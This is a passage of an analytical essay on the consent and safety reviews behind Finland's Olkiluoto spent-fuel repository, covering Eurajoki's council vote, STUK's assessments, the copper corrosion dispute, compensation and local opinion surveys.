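Separating the repository from the question of a new reactor changed how members could vote. The existing fuel needed a permanent place whether or not Finland built another reactor, so an opponent of nuclear power could consistently support burying it. In the Commerce Committee, all 17 members who took part in May 2001 backed the repository, including Janina Andersson of the Greens. A year later, five of them, including Andersson, voted in committee against enlarging it for the fifth reactor. Their only stated reason was that they opposed the reactor.

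The Environment Committee reversed its position. In Finnish Parliament's *Ympäristövaliokunnan lausunto 8/2002 vp* (2002), it asked Parliament to annul the extension along with the reactor, and the four dissenting members objected because they wanted the reactor. The committee also wrote that Finland had not yet finally solved the disposal of nuclear waste. This is consistent with its 2001 opinion, which called the approval an interim decision. Members who had accepted that description had reason to be annoyed if the reactor's supporters treated the matter as settled.

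The whole Parliament was similarly divided. On 24 May 2002 it approved the reactor by 107 votes to 92, Nuclear Engineering International reported, after ministers had split 10 to 6. The Green League, a member of the governing coalition, considered leaving the Government over the result, according to The Baltic Times' *Finland approves first nuclear reactor since Chernobyl*. If Parliament had voted on the repository and the reactor together in 2001, the repository would almost certainly not have passed by 159 to 3, and it might not have passed at all. Posiva, which had asked for the two to be separated, presumably understood this.

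The separation weakened the position of opponents of nuclear power, who gave up one of their better arguments against the reactor by voting for the repository. To keep that argument, they would have had to vote to leave existing waste without a destination, which would have been hard to defend to the public or to people living next to the fuel pools.

Nobody can say whether the repository decided the 2002 vote. According to NS Energy (2002), the Government argued for the reactor mainly on the grounds of electricity supply, stable prices and replacing coal, and public opinion had become slightly more favourable since 1993. But the reactor would have been rejected if eight of its supporters had voted against it, so progress on waste could have decided the result by persuading only a few members.

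## How much was known about safety when each consent was given?

Eurajoki's council cast its only vote 16 months before Parliament voted in May 2001. By the time of Parliament's vote, Posiva had a design, a site and a favourable statement from STUK, but it did not yet have a canister of acceptable quality, a tunnel at repository depth or a safety assessment specific to Olkiluoto.

| Step | Who decides | Main safety document | Test | What could still be undone |
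| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council vote, January 2000 | Eurajoki's council | TILA-99, Posiva's 1999 safety assessment | None in law; the council only had to be in favour | Everything, since nobody had started digging |
| Decision in principle, December 2000 | Government | STUK's preliminary safety assessment | No known reason why a safe facility could not be built | Everything |
| Ratification, May 2001 | Parliament | The same assessment | None specific to safety | Everything, though large-scale digging could now begin |
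| Construction licence, November 2015 | Government | Posiva's 2012 safety case and STUK's review | Posiva must show that the facility can be built to be safe | The project, at the cost of 11 years of digging |
| Operating licence, October 2026 | Government | Posiva's updated safety case and STUK's review | The finished facility must meet the safety requirements | The project, at the cost of a finished facility |
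| Commissioning, not yet complete | STUK | Test results and STUK's inspection | All conditions for safe operation must hold | The same, until the first canister goes into the rock |
| Closure, after the 2120s | Future authorities | The latest safety case at that time | Depends on the law at that time | Only by mining the canisters out again |

The council had at most about three weeks to consider STUK's findings before it voted on 24 January 2000. Palonen dates STUK's statement to the same month and mentions it first, so councillors may have been able to read it before voting. The municipality had signed its compensation agreement with Posiva in May 1999, before anyone had independently reviewed TILA-99. But the councillors were not relying only on Posiva's own claims, because STUK had reviewed earlier summary reports of the research, published in 1985, 1992 and 1996, without questioning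 the programme.

### From no known obstacle to proof

In 2000 STUK only had to look for obstacles to safety, whereas for the later licences Posiva had to prove that the repository would be safe. An expert who thought Posiva had a 70% chance of eventually demonstrating safety might have had no obstacle to report in 2000, but could not have supported a construction licence on the same evidence.

STUK did more than the law required. It compared Posiva's plans with each of the Government's 1999 safety rules, except those it could judge only later, such as the rules on operating instructions and staff qualifications. In the summary of the assessment, which Ruokola edited, STUK concluded that the design and site had "good potential" for meeting the long-term requirements. In the chapter on long-term safety, it went further and concluded that they did comply, but only if the barriers as a whole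 performed about as well as Posiva assumed. This is a big condition, because Posiva still had to study how the barriers would perform.

### What TILA-99 calculated

Vieno and Nordman (1999), two researchers at Finland's Technical Research Centre, assessed the long-term safety of the four candidate sites for Posiva in the 253-page TILA-99 report, *Safety assessment of spent fuel disposal in Hästholmen, Kivetty, Olkiluoto and Romuvaara*. They assumed that a single canister failed in some way and calculated how fast radioactive substances would pass through the clay and rock into a drinking-water well.

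In this calculation, the doses come mainly from a small group of long-lived substances that dissolve easily, such as iodine-129 and carbon-14. Between 1% and 12% of these would escape as soon as water reached the fuel. Clay and rock do little to hold them back, but these substances make up at most about a thousandth of the fuel's radioactivity. Strontium-90 and caesium-137 cause most of the radioactivity for the first few hundred years, but even if a canister leaked, they would decay almost completely on the way to the surface. Plutonium and similar elements last far longer but dissolve poorly and move slowly.

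Under the safety rules, the most exposed people could receive no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year from the repository for at least the first several thousand years. People receive a few millisieverts a year from natural sources. After that period, the rules limited how much of each radioactive substance could reach the environment. For unlikely accidents, STUK multiplied the dose by the probability of the accident and compared the result with the limit.

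STUK used TILA-99 to check several kinds of failure:

| What goes wrong | Calculated result | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One canister has a pinhole from the start, and the clay and rock work as planned | Under 0.000001 mSv a year in the first 10,000 years | Under 1/100,000 |
| The pinhole grows early on and the clay around it deteriorates | 0.0001 to 0.001 mSv a year for each canister | 1/1,000 to 1/100 |
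| All the canisters fail between 10,000 and 50,000 years from now | Tin-126 comes closest to its limit, at 0.3 gigabecquerels a year | 30% of the release limit |
| Rock movement after an ice age breaks some tens of canisters | About 2 mSv a year | 20 times the dose limit, before allowing for probability |

These results are mostly reassuring. The 4,000 tonnes that the Government approved would fill about 2,000 canisters. If the doses from each canister add up, between 100 and 1,000 canisters would have to develop growing holes in the first few thousand years to reach the dose limit. That is very unlikely if canisters fail independently, but less unlikely if the failures share a cause, such as an unnoticed welding fault. STUK complained that TILA-99 paid too little attention to failures that cause one another.

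Rock movement is the most worrying case. Its probability had to be below about 5% for the expected dose to stay under the limit. STUK judged that the probability was low enough if Posiva chose the location well. But it also wrote that any numerical estimate was highly uncertain, so its conclusion rested more on expert judgement than on calculation.

The results also depended heavily on the model. In a Swedish assessment of nearly the same design from the same year, a canister with a pinhole released nothing for 200,000 years, whereas STUK's growing-pinhole case had releases within the first few thousand years. Both results were within the limits, but the large difference suggests that nobody could yet predict very well how a damaged canister would behave.

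### What the reviewers left open

STUK also hired ten outside specialists from Britain, Sweden, the United States and Canada, who met in Helsinki in September 1999. They recommended approval. They agreed that the canister and clay could contain the fuel for at least hundreds of thousands of years if four conditions held:

- The canisters had no defects to begin with.
- The chemistry around them stayed stable.
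- Corrosive substances could move through the clay only by slow diffusion.
- The surrounding rock stayed mechanically stable.

In the rest of their report, they raised doubts about all four. They wanted Posiva to estimate how often welds would be faulty and to study how ice ages might cause fresh and salty water to alternate around the repository. They also wanted a study of how the clay might degrade, for instance if the canister's iron rusted and expanded, pushing the clay aside. They warned that the rock at Olkiluoto was relatively weak and under high horizontal stress, so it might break where the tunnels met the deposition holes.

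They also criticised TILA-99's "what if" approach more generally. In one scenario a canister disappears, with no explanation of what destroyed it. In the scenario with poor clay, Vieno and Nordman changed how released substances mixed with water, but did not consider whether the poor clay would make the canister fail sooner. Such a calculation can show that the other barriers would cope with a failure, but not how likely the failure is or what else would go wrong at the same time.

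The reviewers also doubted that TILA-99 was as pessimistic as Posiva claimed. For example, it assumed about ten times as much dilution of the radioactive substances in the well water as an earlier Swedish study had. With the Swedish figure, doses would be ten times higher, and as few as 10 to 100 canisters with growing holes could be enough to bring them to the limit. TILA-99 also assumed that Posiva would avoid placing canisters near fractures that carry a lot of water. The reviewers thought this was sensible but did not accept it as part of the safety argument, because an ice age could turn a dry fracture into a wet one.

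Some gaps were more basic. Posiva had recently made its first full-size canister, but the microstructure of the metal was not good enough. The stations measuring slow movements of the rock had been running for only a few years. Posiva's structural model of each site included about 30 fracture zones, but Posiva had too little data on which way they ran. The reviewers were not sure that fuel from additional reactors would fit in the good rock at Olkiluoto.

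They called Olkiluoto "likely to be a workable site" and did not think any of their criticisms justified refusing the decision in principle. They said Posiva should answer some of the open questions, such as whether the rock was strong enough, before it chose where to dig, and others by 2010, when it expected to apply for a construction licence. It would investigate the rest at the site. STUK agreed that about ten years of research seemed appropriate.

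Most of this work could not have been done before the vote, because the reviewers thought Posiva had learned most of what it could from the surface, and Finnish law did not let it dig to repository depth until Parliament had agreed. Postponing the vote by a few years without allowing digging would have improved the canister research but revealed little more about the rock.

### What Posiva learned underground

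As Onkalo went deeper after 2004, Posiva could measure stress, fractures and water flow in the rock where the canisters would go, instead of inferring them from boreholes.

Posiva kept the site after the investigation, but its plans became more specific. The 1999 application had allowed any depth from 400 to 700 metres, with a tentative design at 500. The final design places the repository at about 430 metres, which avoids the saltier water further down and the depths below 600 metres where STUK had expected the rock to need heavy reinforcement.

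Posiva had planned to apply for the construction licence by 2010. Palonen explains that the design had not been thoroughly tested for long-term performance, so Posiva arranged with STUK to submit preliminary material in 2009 and the full application in 2012. The preliminary material let STUK point out missing data while Posiva still had time to collect it. Posiva's *Interim Summary Report of the Safety Case 2009* (2010) belongs to this stage. The arrangement was sensible, though it also meant that the regulator was helping the applicant learn what approval would require. The outside reviewers had recommended such close contact in 1999 to avoid late surprises.

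In its December 2012 application, Posiva concluded that disposal would be safe if it was done "in accordance with the assumptions used in the Safety Case". A safety case can't really support a stronger conclusion than this conditional one. The conclusion depends on construction quality, because the calculations would no longer describe the real repository if a weld was badly made or the clay was poorly packed.

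STUK (2015) concluded that the facility "can be constructed to be safe" and that radiation doses after closure would stay below the limits "with high probability". In 2000 it had written only that it knew of no reason a safe facility would be impossible. STUK also published a separate review of the safety case for the period after closure.

Despite its approval, STUK wanted Posiva to reduce the uncertainty about the barriers before applying to operate the repository. Nagra's *Finland*, a notice from the Swiss waste organisation, says STUK found safety to be "on a sufficiently high level for granting the construction licence". That wording is accurate, because STUK was judging whether Posiva knew enough to build, and Posiva would have to provide more evidence before it could bury any spent fuel.

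### The dispute over copper

In 2000 STUK described copper as very stable in the conditions it expected underground, and the canister's designers aimed for a lifetime of millions of years. STUK had commissioned a survey of three ways copper might fail sooner: pitting (corrosion concentrated in small spots), cracking under combined stress and corrosion, and creep (the slow deformation of metal under load). The survey concluded that all three needed more research.

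The best-known dispute about the canister is over whether water can corrode copper without oxygen. It took place mainly in Sweden, where the waste company SKB developed the design that Posiva uses. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen, which suggested that the water was attacking the metal. According to standard thermodynamics, this reaction should stop after producing a trace of hydrogen. In 2007 Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and a colleague published new experiments in which the reaction seemed to go much further.

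SKB paid for attempts to repeat the result, including one at Uppsala University, where chemists found no sign of continuing corrosion. Defenders of the design thought the hydrogen in the earlier experiments had come from another source. The critics also pointed to visibly corroded copper that SKB had dug up after about 20 years in heated clay at its Äspö underground laboratory. SKB attributed this corrosion to oxygen trapped in the clay when the experiment began, which would run out in a sealed repository.

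The thermodynamic argument and the failed replications make the standard view more likely. Both sides accept that sulphide, which microbes in groundwater can produce, corrodes copper even without oxygen. The clay is meant to keep most of the sulphide away from the canister.

In January 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve SKB's repository without more evidence on the copper, including its corrosion in oxygen-free water and pitting. Sweden's radiation safety regulator had looked at much the same evidence and recommended approval. SKB supplied more evidence, and the Swedish Government approved the repository in January 2022. Most of this happened after Eurajoki's council had voted.

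If corrosion made the copper shell last only a hundredth as long as intended, that would not by itself make the repository unsafe, provided the clay and rock work. The shell is about 5 centimetres thick, so corrosion spread evenly over it would have to remove 5 micrometres a year to get through in 10,000 years. In its 2000 calculation, STUK assumed that canisters would begin to fail at that point, and the releases still came to at most 30% of the limit. Pitting or cracking that opened many canisters in the first few thousand years would be more serious.

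### The review of 2022 to 2026

STUK's original deadline was the end of 2023. The ministry extended it in stages to the end of June 2026, and STUK still needed another five weeks. In the last third of 2024 alone, STUK received several updated parts of the application. Posiva had to describe every late technical change in detail, however small, so that STUK could check its effect on long-term safety. These checks follow from the conditional conclusion of 2012, because a design change may alter an assumption behind the calculations.

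On 4 August 2026 STUK concluded that the facility met the safety requirements. It also proposed that Posiva add to some of its plans and, as Xinhua reported, update the long-term safety case once the disposal system was operating. The licence requires this update by October 2036.

If Posiva started in early 2027 and buried 60 canisters a year, it would have nearly 600 underground by then, about 18% of the total. The real number will probably be lower, because Posiva will need time to reach full speed. Antti Tynkkynen, who manages the project at STUK, told World Nuclear News that operation would bring the first experience of how the plans and systems work in practice. It should show how often welds fail inspection and how well the machines place the clay, which is relevant to the faulty canisters that worried the reviewers in 1999. It will show almost nothing about how copper and clay behave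 over 100,000 years.

### Consent to investigate, or commitment in advance?

Defenders of the early vote can say that Eurajoki agreed only to an investigation, and that later safety reviews protected it from a bad repository. Critics can answer that the municipality committed itself before the evidence was in. In *Regulatory Review and Assessment of the 2012 Construction License Application*, a 2014 conference paper, the STUK officials Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen unintentionally supported both views. They wrote that the Government decided in 2000 that Olkiluoto would be the site of the repository, and that Posiva could proceed by building Onkalo.

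The legal documents mostly support the view that this was consent to investigate. STUK called the decision in principle an interim milestone and said Finland could reconsider at each of the two licences and at the closure of the repository. The Finnish Government's decision took the project only as far as underground research, with no compensation if a later government refused the construction licence. Posiva had also named Hästholmen, in Loviisa, as its second choice if Olkiluoto proved impractical.

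The 15-year limit on applying for a construction licence supports this case only partly. It stopped Posiva from keeping an unused approval indefinitely, but Posiva could meet the deadline by applying, without having to prove anything by then. Once Posiva had applied, the limit did not require anyone to renew the consent. The operating licence came almost 27 years after the council's vote.

Being able to retrieve the spent fuel gives Finland longer to correct a mistake. Posiva did not originally design the repository for retrieval, but in 1999 it reported that retrieval would be feasible with much the same technology as construction and disposal. The outside reviewers wanted Posiva to demonstrate this in practice eventually.

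The harder problem is knowing when to retrieve a canister. STUK thought it impossible to monitor the buried canisters directly without making the repository less safe, since cables and instruments could open paths for water. So a canister could leak for a long time before anyone had a reason to dig it up. STUK also expected recovery to be practical only while the canister and clay still contained the fuel, so it would become difficult at about the time it was needed. Retrievability is therefore most useful if people find a fault by other means, such as learning that a batch of welds was bad, or if they change their minds for reasons unrelated to leaks. It is worth having as a condition of consent, but it can't replace good evidence before burial.

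The case for commitment in advance rests mainly on what Posiva had already spent. Posiva designed Onkalo's tunnel both for research and as the later way into the repository, so construction advanced throughout the investigation. When the Government considered the operating licence, work at the site had begun 22 years earlier, as eNCA noted, and the encapsulation plant had been built.

Money already spent on a project is a bad reason to continue it, but the work it paid for can be a good one. Suppose that Olkiluoto and Hästholmen would have cost the same to develop in 2000. By 2015 Posiva had paid for much of the work at Olkiluoto and none at Hästholmen, so finishing at Olkiluoto was much cheaper than starting again. Posiva also knew far more about the rock at Olkiluoto. A modest disadvantage of Olkiluoto that would have tipped the choice towards Hästholmen in 2000 would no longer have justified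 moving in 2015, even to someone who ignored past spending.

Safety was supposed to be exempt from this kind of comparison, since the law barred the Government from accepting an unsafe repository, however cheap it was to finish. But STUK had to decide what counted as "high probability" and how much uncertainty was tolerable, and a regulator may find it harder to be strict when rejection would mean abandoning decades of work. There is no direct evidence that this influenced STUK. It let the last review run more than two and a half years late, which is some evidence that it did not give in to pressure over the schedule.

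That delay shows that STUK could make Posiva wait, but not that it would have refused. In the later reviews, STUK seems to have sent Posiva back to do more work until the answer was good enough. This approach suits problems with canisters, clay and machinery, which Posiva can redesign. It is less suited to problems with the rock, because Posiva could change the repository's depth and layout but would otherwise have had to leave the site.

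The legal description is right about safety, since Posiva had to prove much more after 2001 than before, but it is less convincing about the choice of site. In practice, Eurajoki agreed to an investigation that would lead to a repository unless someone found a serious problem. The council could not make its agreement conditional on its own standard of proof or vote again when the results came in. Palonen writes that the 2015 construction licence had the host community's consent and Parliament's ratification, although the law required neither for that licence.

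The early timing of the council's consent probably made little difference to the outcome in Eurajoki. The evidence for safety was stronger in 2015 than in 2000, so a council that consented in 2000 would most likely have consented in 2015 too. The timing would have mattered if Onkalo had revealed a risk that STUK considered tolerable but most residents did not, because their council no longer had a vote by then.

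## Was Eurajoki's consent informed, free and fair?

Eurajoki's council followed the law, and the courts rejected the challenge to its vote. Kojo and Oksa list foreign scholars who have praised Finland's handling of its spent fuel as "successful" and "democratic". A lawful vote can still be poor consent if the voters knew too little or could not afford to refuse. Finnish social scientists have raised both objections and also asked whom 27 councillors could reasonably speak for.

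### What could the residents know?

The environmental impact assessment was the residents' main opportunity to take part, and few of them used it. Low turnout alone proves little, since people who are content also stay at home. The more serious criticism is that taking part could change very little. Kojo and Kari (2010), in *Pride-effect in a nuclear community*, suggest that the assessment had little influence because its organisers had narrowed the alternatives in advance and more important talks were taking place in private. Residents who wanted several more decades of storage had to comment on an assessment of how and where to bury the fuel, and those who wanted a say in what Eurajoki received for hosting it had no access to the Vuojoki working party.

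Residents' comments did influence what Posiva studied, though probably not what it decided.

According to Kari and colleagues, Finns discussed new forms of citizen participation in the late 1990s but never made a real effort to try them. The candidate municipalities had no funding for it and little experience. Local politicians were also partly responsible, because they preferred to keep the decision in the council. In a 1997 survey, 79% of Eurajoki's policymakers wanted the council to have the final say.

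It was even harder for residents to judge safety. Kojo explains that Finnish candidate municipalities, unlike Swedish ones, could not get money from the national Nuclear Waste Fund for their own information work. They could nominate members to the group that steered publicly funded social research on nuclear waste, but not to those that steered the technical research on safety. They could not commission studies at the State's expense and were unwilling to pay for them themselves. *Perceptions of justice influencing community acceptance of spent nuclear fuel disposal* (Vilhunen, Kojo and colleagues, 2019) concludes that Finnish hosts are poorly placed to deal with expert knowledge about disposal.

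An adviser working for Eurajoki's council would have had a different job from STUK's, though probably not more accurate information. STUK's outside specialists knew far more than any consultant a municipality of about 6,000 people could have hired, but STUK's job was to tell the ministry whether it knew of any obstacle to safety. The councillors also needed someone to explain, in the three weeks they had at most, which of the open questions mattered to Eurajoki and how bad the answers might be. STUK was aware that residents had questions of their own, and published a study of what people in three candidate municipalities needed to know about safety and how the regulator could tell them (STUK 1997).

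Patients can give informed consent to surgery without being able to check the surgeon's reasoning, as long as somebody explains the main risks and how uncertain they are. By that standard the council was probably informed well enough, provided that councillors read STUK's review, which made clear how preliminary the evidence was. It is harder to say whether most residents were. Eurajoki's mayor, Lakaniemi, says that people in nuclear municipalities are much better informed than other Finns, and mentions a visitor centre that receives 15,000 people a year. But when Vilhunen and colleagues surveyed Eurajoki in the winter of 2016–2017 about a second repository, planned by Fennovoima, half of the respondents said they had received too little information about it and the alternatives. The survey is weak evidence about 2000, but it suggests that decades of contact with one nuclear company do not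 ensure that residents are informed about another's plans.

### The closed minutes

Researchers could read the minutes of the Vuojoki working party only after a decision by the Supreme Administrative Court in June 2006. By then more than six years had passed since the council's vote, Parliament had ratified the decision in principle, and Posiva had been digging for two years.

The council approved the agreement with Posiva in an ordinary vote on 3 May 1999, and Kojo cites an article about it from two days later in the regional newspaper, *Satakunnan Kansa*. Residents could therefore find out roughly what Eurajoki would get, but not how the negotiators had arrived at those terms, or that the companies' comments had led the municipality to delete a reference to increased safety risks from its petition to the State.

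There was a decent reason to keep the talks private while they lasted. Eurajoki was bargaining with two companies and competing with Loviisa, so it would have been foolish to publish the lowest offer it would accept. But that reason no longer applied once everyone had signed, so it can't explain why the minutes stayed closed while Parliament was considering the repository and for five years afterwards. Lakaniemi describes the main policy of TVO and Posiva as "unconditional transparency", which is hard to reconcile with the closed minutes, whoever wanted them closed.

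Publishing the minutes in 2000 probably would not have changed the council's vote, because the councillors already knew the terms. The deleted safety argument might have mattered more to members of Parliament, who were relying partly on Eurajoki's support.

The silence also affected what other countries learned from Finland. Kojo lists seven publications that describe the smooth Finnish process without mentioning the compensation negotiations, including the record of the international workshop in Turku in 2001. He thinks the omission was partly due to ignorance and perhaps partly deliberate. Kojo and Kari call compensation "something of a taboo" in the siting of nuclear waste.

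### A fair share or a bribe?

Vilhunen and colleagues cite two views that bear on whether Eurajoki should be paid. Andrew Blowers, a British social scientist who studies communities with nuclear facilities, argues that they have "a moral claim on society" because they carry a burden that others avoid. On this view, it would be unfair not to pay Eurajoki. Hannis and Rawles, who write about the ethics of nuclear waste, argue that local acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody may obtain it by bribery. These views can both be right if a fair share can be distinguished from a bribe.

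Payment for hosting a repository naturally depends on hosting it, just as rent depends on a tenant moving in, so the fact that the payment depended on a yes doesn't show that it was a bribe. It seems more useful to ask who gets the money and what it is meant to influence. A bribe rewards decision-makers for neglecting their duty, whereas compensation goes to the people who bear the burden and should leave them free to judge whether that burden is acceptable.

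By this test, most of the Eurajoki deal was compensation. Posiva's money went into a public home for the elderly, and nothing in Kojo's account suggests that anyone paid a councillor. The municipality itself asked for the money, and for less than it might have got. This makes bribery less plausible, but one could instead object that Eurajoki accepted too low a price.

The deletion of the safety argument is harder to defend. The companies used their role in the negotiations to influence what a public body told the State about risk, and money should not affect that kind of judgement. However, they only commented on a draft, and the municipality made the change.

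Whether Eurajoki's consent was free also depends on whether it could afford to refuse. A pure offer leaves people no worse off if they turn it down. Posiva's part of the deal was mostly like that, since Eurajoki would have lost only a new building and tax revenue that it did not yet have. But TVO's part offset the tax refunds that Eurajoki owed after TVO's appeals, so a councillor who voted no in January 2000 could reasonably fear a hole in the budget. This put pressure on councillors, although there is no evidence that TVO appealed in order to create it, and the municipality itself insisted on settling the matter before the vote.

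Blowers, who introduced the idea of the "nuclear oasis", argues more broadly that such communities accept more nuclear activity because they have little power to refuse. Eurajoki depended on TVO, its biggest employer and a major taxpayer. This made refusal harder but not impossible, since Eurajoki was already dependent in 1993, when its council tightened its ban on disposal. More recently, Pyhäjoki, which had welcomed Fennovoima's planned reactor, opposed hosting a repository for the reactor's spent fuel.

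Kojo and Kari describe how Sweden's last two candidate municipalities negotiated jointly with the waste company SKB and secured benefits for both the municipality it would choose and the one it would not. Under such an arrangement, a council has less reason to fear that it will lose the money to a rival by voicing doubts. Eurajoki and Loviisa competed instead, which was better for the companies than for either municipality.

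### Whom did 27 councillors speak for?

The council voted 20 to 7 in favour, or 74%, compared with 59% of residents in 1999. If councillors had split in the same proportion as residents, the vote would have been 16 to 11. Support was therefore higher on the council than among residents, though most residents were also in favour. The 59% probably comes from a telephone poll that Posiva paid for in early 1999, which covered about a tenth of the population, a large sample for a local poll.

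A referendum would have been a better test of consent. On these figures, voters would probably have approved the repository, and opponents would have had one less reason to complain. Local anti-nuclear groups later petitioned unsuccessfully for an advisory referendum on reactors. In the 2016–2017 survey, 60% of Eurajoki respondents wanted a referendum on Fennovoima's repository. Some of this support was presumably tactical, since people who wanted a referendum were also more likely to oppose the project.

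By June 2008 there was no longer a clear majority for the repository. Kari, Kojo and Litmanen sent a postal survey to 1,200 people in Eurajoki and 1,800 in neighbouring municipalities. In Eurajoki, 245 people (20%) replied. Their answers on whether TVO's and Fortum's nuclear waste should go to Olkiluoto are shown below; the remaining respondents were neutral.

| Group in Eurajoki | Agree, % | Disagree, % |
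| --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 42 | 36 |
| Men | 52 | 27 |
| Women | 33 | 43 |
| Income under €10,000 a year | 27 | 41 |
| Income of €60,000 or more | 67 | 17 |
| Born 1940–1949 | 45 | 28 |
| Born 1990 or later | 31 | 54 |

With 245 replies, a lead of six percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the gap between men and women is too large for that. The figures for income and age are less precise because the groups are small. The youngest respondents were teenagers who were at most ten years old when the council voted.

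People with low incomes and little education were less likely to reply, which probably makes the overall result look a little too favourable to the repository. But the replies included too few Centre Party supporters, who tended to favour it.

In Eurajoki the poorest residents were the least willing to accept the repository, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that poor people accept a risk because they need the money. One possible reason is that better-paid residents were more likely to work for the nuclear companies or do business with them. But in the 2016–2017 survey, only about 15% of respondents said that disposal would benefit just the well-off, while around 40% said that decision-makers were not listening enough to disadvantaged people.

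Surveys put support at 59% in 1999 and 42% in 2008, but these figures do not show that support fell. The earlier figure probably comes from telephone interviews and the later one from a postal form with a neutral option, which almost a quarter of respondents chose. A survey that repeats the same question every year measures change better, and the only long series of this kind belongs to the energy industry.

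### Who paid for the polls?

Kari and colleagues list the earlier surveys of Eurajoki's residents. The table adds their own and the one by Vilhunen and colleagues.

| Year | Subject | Who paid for it or ran it | Eurajoki sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year from 1984 | Attitudes to energy, with a question on burying waste | Power companies and their association | Small, enlarged in 2004 |
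| 1994 | Nuclear waste | Osmo Kurki, University of Jyväskylä | 300 people, 49% replied |
| 1996 | Environmental effects of disposal | Public research programme | 600 people, just under half replied |
| 1998 and 2006 | The municipality's image | Posiva | Not stated |
| 1999 | Acceptance of the repository | Posiva | About 10% of residents |
| 2006–2007 | Land use around Olkiluoto | Consultants working on a land use plan | 1,500 people including Rauma, 52% replied |
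| 2007 | Trust in safe disposal | Johanna Aho, for a master's thesis | 400 people, 49% replied |
| 2008 | Effects of the repository and need for information | National nuclear waste research programme | 1,200 people, 20% replied |
| 2016–2017 | Fairness of a second repository | University researchers | 250 interviews, about a third of those contacted |

The companies had a practical reason to survey residents. Kurki wrote in his report on the 1994 survey that TVO could keep to its schedule only if more than half of the councillors favoured the repository, which in practice required the support of at least half of the residents. Kari and colleagues see such surveys as a tool for monitoring local opinion and checking whether a company's communication works. They contrast this with Sweden, where several projects brought residents into a dialogue about the waste.

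Independent research was also not clearly separate from company research. Kurki became Posiva's communications manager in 1996, and Aho worked in the same department. Even the 2008 project had a Posiva representative in its mentor group, though the group met only twice in three years.

The two surveys from 2008 allow a rough check on whether the sponsors' money distorted the answers. In the industry's survey, 41% of Eurajoki's residents agreed that nuclear waste can be buried safely in Finnish bedrock, compared with 32% in the university survey. Small samples could explain part of the difference, so this is weak evidence of bias. The industry's series also includes results that did not help its case. In 2000, the year of the council's vote, 45% of residents agreed and 41% disagreed. Agreement rose to 53% in 2003, with only 23% disagreeing, but in 2004 41% agreed and 43% disagreed.

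Residents were less confident just after digging began at Onkalo in the summer of 2004 than they had been when the council consented. Kari and colleagues suggest that the start of digging made the project more real to people. The industry also enlarged its local sample that year, which may account for some of the change.

Company control seems to have affected access to survey findings more than the answers people gave. The Jyväskylä and Tampere researchers asked for the report on the 2006–2007 land use survey, but TVO never gave it to them.

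There is little recent evidence of local opinion. Posiva wrote in its annual report for 2025 that acceptance of final disposal remained high, citing the industry's energy attitudes survey. Finnish Energy's *Opinions on nuclear power in 2025* (2025) gives the views of 1,016 people from across the country on nuclear power in general, not those of Eurajoki's residents on the repository. The latest independent survey of Eurajoki seems to be from 2016–2017. It found that 64% opposed a repository for Fennovoima's fuel and 17% accepted it, but it had no question about Posiva's. When the Government licensed Posiva's repository in October 2026, there was apparently no up-to-date independent measure of what the people living next to it thought.

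### People who can't be asked

Most of the people the repository might harm have not been born. They will get none of the electricity, and those who live after it closes will get none of the tax revenue either. They also can't refuse the risk, so if it were always wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent, building the repository would be wrong.

But storage would be wrong too, because future people can't consent to guarding and repairing the stores. Stored fuel needs active protection. At Olkiluoto, for example, TVO had to protect its enlarged store against the crash of a large aircraft. Since the fuel already exists, the choice between storage and burial can't be settled by lack of consent. It is more useful to ask which option future people would have better reason to accept.

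The answer may differ between the next few centuries and the distant future, a distinction that Vilhunen and colleagues say researchers have generally overlooked. Burial would spare people living in 2200 the work and cost of storage, but they would lose the chance to deal with the fuel cheaply if someone had found a better method. People living 20,000 years from now would be better off with burial if the stores would otherwise have been abandoned, but worse off if storage would have lasted until a better method arrived. Storage depends on every generation in between doing its part, so burial seems the better option for the distant future, provided that the safety case is roughly right.

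Critics such as the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argue that international principles on nuclear waste understate the unfairness to later generations. Finnish law gives later generations the same protection from radiation as today's, which is meant to make up for their lack of consent. This is a sensible substitute, but the bargain is still unequal because today's residents get jobs, services and a low tax rate along with the risk, while later residents will have only the risk.

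Eurajoki's residents were divided about this. In the 2016–2017 survey, 38% said that burying the waste in bedrock was unfair to future generations, while 36% disagreed. But 85% agreed that the present generation has a duty to decide on final disposal and not shift the responsibility to later ones, so at least 23% must have agreed with both statements. These people apparently accepted the duty but disliked this way of fulfilling it, or saw burial as the least unfair option.

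Agreement about the duty also had a correlation of about zero with acceptance of Fennovoima's repository, whereas people who thought burial was fair to future generations were more likely to accept it (0.28). The first result isn't surprising, because almost everybody agreed about the duty, so it couldn't explain much of the difference in acceptance. Appeals to responsibility, which Lakaniemi and the Government both made, therefore don't address the actual disagreement, since most opponents also thought that their own generation should deal with the waste.

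### Earned trust or deference?

Trust in institutions made all of this easier, but researchers disagree about whether the institutions had earned it. Markku Lehtonen and his colleagues interviewed experts and stakeholders in the nuclear sectors of Finland, France, Germany and Spain (summarised in SciPod, 2023). They found that counter-expertise, meaning critics with enough technical knowledge to check official claims, remained weak in Finland. They attribute this largely to ideological trust in the state, a general trust that doesn't depend much on how the state has handled nuclear waste. Lehtonen considers some mistrust healthy because it makes people look for mistakes.

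The Finnish debate over the repository supports this view. Journalists tended to get their information from STUK and Posiva, and the Finnish media paid little attention to the dispute over copper corrosion, which reached a court in Sweden. Opponents in the other candidate municipalities lost their reason to campaign once Posiva had chosen Olkiluoto, so fewer people were left to question the experts.

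Simple deference doesn't fit the survey evidence very well, though. Nearly 80% of Eurajoki respondents in 2016–2017 considered STUK morally reliable on nuclear waste, but only 36% said the same of the ministry, 23% of Fennovoima and 22% of the Government. People who trusted the state ideologically should not have rated its regulator and its ministers so differently. Finns as a whole also had more faith in the nuclear authorities than in waste disposal. In a 2007 Eurobarometer survey, 51% of them disagreed that radioactive waste can be disposed of safely and 45% agreed, which put Finland in the middle of the European range. A deferential public would have believed the experts on this too. Many Finns seem to have let the project go ahead without being convinced it was safe.

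Kojo and Kari's explanation, local pride, is closer to earned trust, because the pride was tied to companies people knew and did not extend to newcomers. In the later survey, residents who trusted Fennovoima more were also more accepting of its repository (0.36). Trust in the regulator, STUK, had no clear relation to acceptance, so residents could trust it to enforce the rules and still not want the company.

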